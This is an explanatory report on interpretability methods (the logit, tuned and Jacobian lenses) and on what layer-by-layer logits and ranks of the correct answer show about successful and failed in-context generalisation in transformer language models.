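# Layer-by-layer logit and rank analysis of correct answers in transformers, in successful and failed in-context generalisation

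## Transformers, layers and learning from examples in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the line "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →", a capable model continues with "Lima", even though the prompt does not include an instruction to name capitals. The completed pairs are demonstrations, and "Peru" is the query. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model performs a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

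When the model answers incorrectly, the wrong word alone is poor evidence of why. Researchers have therefore begun to measure, after each layer of computation, how strongly the model would favour the correct answer, "Lima", if it had to answer at that point. They can do this because of how a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, builds up its predictions.

### From tokens to a prediction

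Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2), then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which updates the vector at every position in the text.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. For a given position, a head compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the prompt above, the model predicts from the vector at the last arrow. That vector starts as the embedding of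 an arrow and holds no information about Peru or capitals, so attention has to bring in both.

The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, is a small network that works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving stored facts, such as which city is the capital of Peru. The survey presents this division of labour as a tendency, and exceptions are easy to find.

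Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that layer's attention update but before its MLP update. The vector after any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The paper also reports hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a piece of information and adding its negative. If a model computes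 an answer and then loses it, either some such mechanism must have cancelled the answer or a competing answer must have outgrown it.

After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a word. A final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size and applies a learned scale. Then the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, turns the vector into one score per token. These scores are the logits. A softmax converts them into probabilities:

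$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws the next token from this distribution or simply takes the most probable one.

A token's logit means little alone, because the softmax computes each token's probability from the logits of all tokens. Suppose a toy vocabulary has three words, and the correct answer, "Lima", has a logit of 5, "Nairobi" 3 and "Quito" 1. The softmax gives "Lima" a probability of 87%. If later layers raise "Lima" to 6 and "Nairobi" to 8, the probability of "Lima" drops to 12% even though its logit has gone up. Its rank, which is its place when all tokens are ordered from highest to lowest logit, falls from 1 to 2.

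### What the model would predict after layer 10

Write $u_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds. In a model with $L$ layers, the final logits are then

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}\left(h_{10} + u_{11} + u_{12} + \dots + u_L\right) W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. *MMNeuron* (2024), a study of models that process images as well as text, splits the computation in this way and then sets the later updates to zero. What remains is $\mathrm{Norm}(h_{10})\,W_U$, a complete set of logits from a model that stopped after layer 10. One can look up "Lima" in it, note its logit, probability and rank, and do the same at layer 11. This is the logit lens, the basic instrument of the whole field.

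The unembedding is likely to work on intermediate vectors because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The vector after layer 10 is therefore one of the terms in the final vector, and anything in it that points towards "Lima" still does so at the end if nothing cancels it. Training alone doesn't guarantee this, since it rewards only the final prediction, and a network could conceivably compute the same function while scrambling its vectors at every layer before the last. Addition also lets us split a logit by component. A token's logit is the product of the last vector with that token's column of the unembedding, so *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) can divide the logit into the shares that each attention and MLP block contributed. Normalisation makes this division slightly inexact. For a fixed input, though, it comes close to multiplying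 every share by the same number, which is how Elhage and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues after them, justify leaving it out of their equations.

However, "what the model would predict after layer 10" is hypothetical, because the model never stops there. A vector that looks like noise when passed through the unembedding may still hold a lot of information that layer 11 can use.

How much the last layers change the residual stream also varies. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) repeats an observation from earlier work that the stream often barely changes near the end, so the early layers determine the prediction and the later ones mostly pass it along. If this were true of every input, an answer ranked first in the middle layers could hardly lose that rank by the final layer.

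### Copying, recall and inference

The term "in-context learning" has two meanings in the literature, and mixing them up has caused confusion. In this report, it means the ability to do a specific task from a few examples. It can also mean the more general tendency of language models to predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, because they have more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two meanings and measures the second.

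Even within the narrower sense, a model can produce a correct output in different ways, the simplest of which is copying. If the query were "Japan" again, the model could find "Japan → Tokyo" earlier in the prompt and repeat "Tokyo" without inferring what the pairs have in common.

"Lima" does not occur in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it, but it could have recalled it from training text, which contains many mentions of capitals. The demonstrations may only have indicated which familiar task to perform. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that models recognise a world-capitals task like this one even when none of the demonstrations resembles the query.

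The remaining possibility is that the model infers a rule it did not have before and applies it to a new case. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses prompts that call for this. Each prompt shows four labelled pairs of numbers, and the model has to label a fifth. Under one of the hidden rules, the label is A if the two numbers sum to more than 7 and B otherwise. Both labels occur in the prompt, so the model can copy either letter, but it can't copy the choice between them. Blind guessing is right half the time.

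Only this last case is strictly in-context generalisation, which means applying the rule that the demonstrations show to a new query whose answer the model cannot copy from the prompt. The capitals prompt is a weak test of this because the model could answer it by recall alone.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates recall from inference, which can both give the right answer, by changing the labels in the demonstrations. It covers 16 classification datasets and three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). When labels are assigned at random, the pairing of input and label carries no information, so any success must come from recognising the task. When arbitrary symbols replace meaningful labels, such as "0" and "1" for negative and positive reviews, the model has to learn the pairing from the prompt. Random labels gave roughly the same accuracy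 at every model size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat the chance baseline by around 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with model size and with the number of demonstrations, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with ordinary labels.

These models are old now, and the separation between recognition and learning was never complete. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the strange symbols back onto a concept from training, which would make its apparent learning a more elaborate form of recognition. For example, a model that has inferred that "1" means "positive" still relies on a concept of a positive review that came from training.

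Whether a rule is new to a model depends on its training data, which outsiders can seldom check for a commercial language model. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch. Each task was a linear rule whose ten hidden weights can be pictured as a direction in space, and the transformer had to predict outputs from up to 50 examples. The training rules came only from a cap of directions around a fixed pole. When the cap reached less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the models did well on unseen rules inside the cap and failed outside it. With wider caps they did well on every direction, including ones far from anything in training. Solving unseen tasks can therefore mean generalising within the training range or beyond it, and a test that stays close to the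 training tasks won't distinguish the two.

A model can't be faulted for missing a rule that the demonstrations leave open. If four labelled pairs fit two candidate rules that give different answers for a fifth input, neither answer is the right inference. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) requires any test of rule inference to include enough examples to tell the candidate rules apart, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) checks whether the demonstrations single out one concept before examining which parts of it a model has recovered.

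Copying is easier to detect when it gives a different answer from the rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a prompt from made-up words in *From Copying to Composition*. The prompt defines an ending for each of four properties: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It includes three of the four combinations, among them "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied form, eight clearly preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result. Pythia, an older open family, copied even at 12 billion parameters, while Qwen3 composed the correct form at 1.7 billion. These results come from a single task, and because its prompt nearly spells out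 the rule, it tests applying a rule more than discovering one.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the copying mechanism that researchers understand best. This attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of whatever came next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat on the mat". The operation takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head searches for positions with that information, finds "sat" and copies it. One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common until the earlier head supplies it. On the capitals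 prompt, where the current token is an arrow, a head that did only this would promote the earlier answers "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Nairobi", because they followed the earlier arrows.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads also match similar tokens, not only identical ones, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones. Their hypothesis has not held up well for learning from demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose combined output forms a compact representation of the task. Adding that vector to a run without demonstrations makes the model perform the task. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling the function-vector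 heads reduced few-shot accuracy far more than disabling the induction heads. When they left intact the heads that scored highly on both measures, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as disabling random heads. Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "in-context learning", since induction heads do matter for the late-token advantage that Olsson and colleagues measured.

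In-context learning may follow a rough order across the layers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes, from experiments on trained transformers, that early layers gather evidence from the demonstrations, the model then pools it into a vector representing the task, and later layers use this vector to process the query. This is still a conjecture for large models, but it gives a reason to expect that the depth at which an answer appears, or fails to appear, is meaningful.

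### Two ways to be wrong

Reading logits at every layer is purely observational, so researchers pair it with other tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's internal states. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero, or replaces it with its average over many prompts, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run, then runs the remaining layers to test what that state causes.

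Yang and colleagues used patching to find where the copying models fail. They replaced the state at the word "many" after layer 4 with the state from a prompt that asked for the other value. If the newly requested combination already appeared in the prompt, every model shifted towards it. The Pythia models rarely produced the combination when they had to build it themselves. The information about the query evidently reached the later layers, but these models usually failed to assemble the correct form.

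Different failures can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose two models both give "Nairobi" as the capital of Peru. In the first, "Lima" ranks thousands of places down at every layer. In the second, "Lima" is the top-ranked token two thirds of the way through the layers, but "Nairobi" overtakes it in the last few. The first model never computed the answer, while the second computed it but did not output it. Can the logits and ranks at intermediate layers distinguish these failures, and how reliable are they when they seem to?

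## How the correct answer is measured at every layer

After any layer $\ell$, the logit lens turns the residual vector $h_\ell$ into a full set of next-token probabilities:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

As before, norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The order of the product varies between papers, depending on whether vectors are rows or columns. The lens needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

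The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist. He or she multiplied vectors from the middle layers of the largest GPT-2 (which has 48 layers) by the model's output matrix and found that the resulting words made sense. The first layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind. Later layers gave better guesses, and the whole distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer. For instance, an early guess after "We train GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

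The post also plotted the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. That token finishes at rank 1 by construction, even when the model is wrong. For example, after "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, but the text continued with "billion". Studying errors requires choosing the token that counts as correct beforehand and tracking it through every layer.

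### From a prompt to a profile

To get the profile of "Lima" for the capitals prompt, we apply the lens at the last arrow, where the model makes its prediction. At other positions, the lens decodes a guess about what follows that position. For example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for running the logit lens, shows a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in which decoding the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 puts "France" first and "Paris" third.

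A low rank at the final position also doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, which may be stored at an earlier position. One of nostalgebraist's prompts contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" next, but the word ranks low at the final position until the last layers. The model appears to have kept the word at the position where it first occurred and retrieved it only in those layers.

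Next comes the final normalisation. The original post left out its learned scale, while the formula above includes it.

We then need the token for the answer and something to compare it with, which can be the whole vocabulary, a short list of answer options or one rival token. The choice of rival depends on which error we suspect. "Nairobi" occurs in the prompt, so comparing the answer with it tests for copying, while comparing the answer with "Quito" tests whether the model confuses neighbouring countries.

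Finally, we repeat the reading at every layer and over many prompts. At the last layer, the lens performs the same computation as the model, so its reading must match the model's real output. Comparing the two is a good check for programming errors, but the last-layer reading adds no information about intermediate states. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language models that give in to a majority, excludes the last layer from its layer ranges for this reason. Layer numbers may not match across papers, because some authors count from 0, some list the embedding separately, and others convert depth to a percentage.

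### Eight measures and a worked example

Here $a$ is the correct token, $b$ is a rival, and $z_\ell(a)$, $p_\ell(a)$ and $r_\ell(a)$ are the correct token's logit, probability and rank after layer $\ell$. The reciprocal rank, $1/r_\ell(a)$, is 1 for the top token and approaches 0 as the rank number grows, so a move from rank 1 to rank 2 changes it much more than a move from 1,001 to 1,002.

The logit difference, $z_\ell(a) - z_\ell(b)$, compares the answer with one rival and ignores every other token. It also gives the ratio of their probabilities:

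$$\frac{p_\ell(a)}{p_\ell(b)} = e^{\,z_\ell(a)-z_\ell(b)}$$

Accuracy among the answer options is the share of prompts on which the correct option has a higher logit than the other options, regardless of the logits of tokens outside the options.

The last two measures are layer numbers. The first is the earliest layer at which the answer ranks first, or the smallest $\ell$ with $r_\ell(a) = 1$. The second is the layer after which the answer stays ranked first through the final layer, and it exists only when the model's final top token is correct. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure called prediction depth, the number of layers after which the model's top token stops changing. Prediction depth is also defined when the model's final answer is wrong, because the top token doesn't have to be correct.

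Now take a vocabulary of four tokens, in which A is correct and B is the rival.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C, D | 1, 0.5, 1.2, 0.8 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 7, 1, 0 |
| Probability of A | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Rank of A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank of A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logit difference, A minus B | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Correct if A and B are the only options | yes | yes | no |

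At layer 10, $e^1$ is 2.72 and the four exponentials sum to about 9.9, so A has a probability of 0.27. A first ranks first in the vocabulary at layer 20, but it doesn't keep that rank because B is ahead at the last of the three layers.

A late-layer collapse is a fall in the correct answer's probability, rank or accuracy in the last layers after it had led earlier. Here, the probability of the correct answer, A, drops from 0.83 to 0.12 even though its logit rises from 4 to 5, because the logit of a rival answer, B, rises more, from 2 to 7.

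Erasure could produce the same fall in probability. If the last layers had left the logits of B, C and D at 2, 1 and 0 and cut A's from 4 to 0.4, A would also end with a probability of 0.12. The two cases look the same in a plot of A's probability, so we also need the logits to tell whether a model "suppresses" the right answer.

The logits of the other tokens also matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. In the example, the logits of C and D stayed the same from layer 20 to the end, so the comparison is easy.

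Normalisation can also lower the answer's probability. If later layers add a lot of material unrelated to the answer, the vector grows, and dividing by its larger size shrinks all the logits together. Halving all four logits at layer 20 would lower A's probability from 0.83 to 0.58 without changing any rank. A fall in probability alone is therefore weak evidence that another candidate has overtaken the answer.

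In real models too, whether a layer appears to help or do harm can depend on the measure used. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) studied the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), using seven neurons that tend to fire together on ordinary text to identify tokens in highly predictable contexts. When all seven were active, the block moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, so accuracy rose, but the average probability of the correct token fell by 0.02.

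### Tokens, ranks and averages

A lens scores single tokens, but many answers are longer. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The simplest solution is to follow only the first token, but this fails when two candidates share it. If the query in the capitals prompt were Costa Rica, "San José" and "San Salvador" would both have the profile for "San".

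*Silent Dissent* uses a stricter rule. For each name, it takes the first token of every content word, leaves out generic words such as "University", removes any token that two competing names share, and records the best rank among the remaining tokens. If no token remains, it drops the name from the relevant statistics. Taking the best of several ranks favours longer names, because a name with four content words gets more chances at a good rank than a name with one.

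When a token is only part of a word, it can also be unclear which word the model is about to write. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The prompt contains demonstrations, so it involves in-context learning, but nobody can say whether "steward" was the better answer. Most studies avoid this problem by using tasks with one agreed solution.

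Spelling variants cause a milder version of the same problem. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Lima" with and without a space in front, and for "lima". If two of these have a probability of 0.3 each and "Nairobi" has 0.4, "Nairobi" ranks first even though the model gives Lima 0.6 in total. If the probability shifts from one spelling to another in late layers, tracking only the first spelling makes the answer's probability appear to collapse. The remedy is to add up the variants' probabilities, or at least to check them.

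The correct answer's rank among the options can differ from its rank in the full vocabulary. At layer 10 of the worked example, A is second in the vocabulary, behind C, but already beats B. Scoring only A against B would therefore show the answer leading by layer 10, while ranking it in the full vocabulary would not show it leading until layer 20. This matters for in-context learning because demonstrations convey the form of the answer as well as the rule. Option accuracy can detect when a model favours the correct label over the wrong one, which may happen before either label is anywhere near the top of the vocabulary ranking.

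Mean rank can also mislead, because a plot of it may reflect only a few prompts where the answer ranks very low. If the answer ranks first on nine prompts and 20,000th on the tenth, the mean rank is about 2,001, although the median is 1 and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.90.

Even a well-behaved average may not match any individual run. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 at layer 20 on every prompt, then stays at 0.9 on half of the prompts and falls to 0.1 on the other half. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which wrongly suggests that every run became unsure. Plotting right and wrong runs separately reveals the split. But because the runs are sorted by their final answer, the two curves must differ at the last layer, so only the earlier layers can provide new information.

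### Why the plain lens can misread a layer

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a concept in an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Besides the additive structure of the residual stream, nostalgebraist points to weight decay as a reason to expect this to be roughly true. Weight decay is a standard training penalty on the squares of the weights. One change of size 2 adds 4 units of penalty, while two changes of size 1 add only 2, so training favours many small steps over one large one. But neither reason guarantees that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer.

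Belrose and colleagues tested the assumption on several families of open models and found that it often fails. The covariance matrices of two layers' vectors became steadily less similar as the distance between the layers grew, a pattern called representational drift. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, the one the unembedding fits. A few dimensions with very large variance added to the problem. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two such dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the covariance from that layer on.

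Leaving out the later layers' updates causes a second problem. If those updates have a nonzero average, the model may depend on it, and the lens then gives the unembedding a vector unlike any it receives in normal use.

This biases the lens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary item over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

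Because of this bias, changes in a profile don't always reflect new evidence. If the lens underestimates a token's probability at one layer, that probability will probably rise at later layers, whatever the prompt. A correct answer can also rank first at layer 20 only because the lens overestimates that token's probability there. A simple control is to track the same token on prompts where it is the wrong answer.

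The plain lens failed to extract plausible predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. nostalgebraist had tried to fix this for GPT-Neo by including the last transformer layer in the lens, but Belrose and colleagues still found nothing interpretable before layer 21 in the 2.7-billion-parameter version. In BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In these two models, an answer that repeats the last word of the prompt would therefore seem to lead in early layers without the model having done any computation to produce it. In GPT-2, intermediate readings almost never looked like the input.

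### The tuned lens

To correct these errors, Belrose and colleagues insert a small trained adjustment before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the directions of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ supplies the average contribution that the plain lens sets to zero. Each layer has its own pair. Training chooses them to minimise

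$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{tuned},\ell}\right)\right]$$

so the lens learns to match the model's own final distribution over ordinary text. It never receives the correct answers. This avoids a common weakness of probes, which can learn to solve a task that the model itself hasn't solved.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the plain lens and had much less bias. The directions that influenced its readings also tended to influence the model's output. Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that mattered most to the lens at layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output. The lens also transferred fairly well to fine-tuned models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly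 as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

Balogh's tests on GPT-2 Small show how much the choice can change a profile. He used 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text, with no few-shot prompts, and measured how often the true next token ranked first.

| Layer | Correct token first, plain lens | Correct token first, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
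| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The two columns have the same shape, but the tuned lens is about five to eight points ahead from layer 0 to layer 9, so the plain lens reaches a given accuracy later. The tuned lens is at 9.0% at layer 0, a level the plain lens passes only at layer 6. From layer 5 upwards, the plain lens lags by one or two layers. Even two layers is a large error in a 12-layer model when reporting the layer at which an answer first leads. GPT-2 is one of the models on which the plain lens works well, so the gap can be wider in others.

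Balogh's results also give a baseline for collapse. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at one or more layers for 47% of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39%, so it gained and then lost the top rank for about 8%. Many of these early leads were probably accidental, since an early layer that ranks "the" first will sometimes be right. A study that reports that the answer appeared and then vanished should show that this happens more often than it would by chance.

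Measures based on a layer number are especially sensitive to the choice of lens. Belrose and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model questions without demonstrations, and compared each question's prediction depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer. They expected hard questions to score high on both. On QQP, which tests whether a model can recognise paraphrased questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the plain one. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on eight of eleven tasks, and the plain lens on the other three.

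Changing the lens doesn't always affect the results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-wise analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no reading questions and found no sign of a significant effect. That check used one random seed and only a few depths.

The tuned lens has its own weakness because it is trained to predict the model's final output. It can do well by predicting what the later layers usually produce, even if the current layer hasn't produced it yet. On the capitals prompt, it might use early signals that the answer will be a city to rank a frequently mentioned city first, which would make the answer seem to form earlier than it does.

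However, this bias should make late-layer collapse harder to detect, because when the final answer is wrong, a lens biased towards the final output should hide an earlier lead of the correct answer. Belrose and colleagues still found such a lead on few-shot prompts with incorrect demonstrations. In one BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The collapse in these in-context runs is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of the plain lens.

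### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, introduced a third lens. It is based on the causal effect that a slight change in an intermediate vector has on the final vector. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the intermediate vector.

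A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix general effects with the peculiarities of that prompt, so they average over many:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The average covers 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues usually stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

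They tested the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the model has to get from a description to Mars and from Mars to "red". The Jacobian lens recovered such concepts more often than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the plain lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens did worst. In the Mars example, it showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and mostly did not show "Mars". In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the plain lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. Swapping concepts along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the model's answers more often than swapping them along the other lenses' directions.

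The Jacobian lens is not necessarily the best tool for following a correct answer, because at most depths it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they built the lens to find words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against treating its output as a next-token prediction, so a rank of 1 for "Lima" does not mean that the model would answer "Lima" if it stopped at that layer.

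The distinction matters most for collapse. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies both lenses to a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" is the top token from layer 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. The plain lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The drop in "spiders" is normal, because the word was a step towards the continuation. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar switch in the last few layers of Claude, where the lens stops showing concepts the model is using and starts showing the next token. Anyone who looks for late-layer collapse with the Jacobian lens has to rule out this normal switch first.

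Like the other two lenses, this one also gives only single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes could not make sense of the top tokens. They don't know whether early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lens fails to decode. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* presents a variant with fewer incoherent tokens in early layers, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes another that sorts a layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each.

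It is also unclear how well the method carries over to other models. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open what happens in smaller ones. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the method failed on one smaller model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. The standard recipe gave unusable readings on these models, and the lens worked only when its target was a state closer to the layer being read.

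The choice between the plain and Jacobian lenses may matter less in later layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared them on Minerva-7B by looking for target words that appear in the model's layers but not in its answer. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens detected such words on 25 prompts and the plain lens on 21. The two lenses gave the target word the same rank in 111 of 125 cases. Gurnee and colleagues also found that all three lenses converge in the last few layers of Claude. In a collapse, the correct answer's final fall is therefore easier to measure than its earlier lead in the middle layers, and most of the doubt is about whether that lead was real.

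## Where the answer forms when the model succeeds

A late fall in the correct answer is a sign of trouble only if successful runs don't show it, so we need to know what a successful run looks like. In most of the tasks below, the correct answer ranks far from the top for the first half of the layers and rises in the second half, often after another word has ranked first. On at least one task, the correct answer finishes first only because the last few layers move it above the word that was leading.

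### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave an early layer-by-layer account of in-context learning. The models they studied, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, are now old. The tasks were to name the capitals of 248 countries and territories, put 1,567 verbs into the past tense, and answer questions about the colours of objects. In the colour questions, the demonstration's answer began with a capital letter, so the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown".

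They used the plain lens to track the query word and the answer at the final position. In one run of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, numbered from 0), the first dozen layers decoded as nonsense. The query word, "Poland", was the top token from layer 15 to 18. The answer, "Warsaw", replaced it at layer 19 and stayed on top through the last layer.

Merullo and colleagues call these stages argument formation, function application and saturation. In their plots of reciprocal rank by layer, the falling curve of the query word crossed the rising curve of the answer, forming an X. The curves crossed about two thirds of the way through the layers in models of very different sizes. The crossing looked sharper in models with more layers, perhaps only because they measured the ranks once per layer. With few layers, the whole first stage can fall between two measurements.

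It is therefore normal for "Poland" to rank first at layer 17 on the way to the right answer. The averaged curves include only prompts that the models answered correctly, so the answer had to rank first by the end. The query word's earlier lead is the real finding, because selecting those prompts did not guarantee it.

In GPT-2 Medium, the MLP block of layer 19 makes the switch by adding a single vector to the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues tested whether this vector encodes the fact about Warsaw or something more general. They wrote prompts that repeated three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China", which lead the model to predict "China" and contain no cue for its capital. When they replaced the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland run, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all countries, the capital's typical rank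 at the last layer improved from about 10th to about 3rd, and it ranked first for 21.3% of them. The corresponding vector for capitalising words put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and the one for past tense did so in 7.8%.

The vector seems to encode the step from a country to its capital, but it is far from reliable. It had no real effect for about 37% of the countries, possibly because the model had only weakly learned their capitals. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the method worked well on the capital-letters task and less well on the other two.

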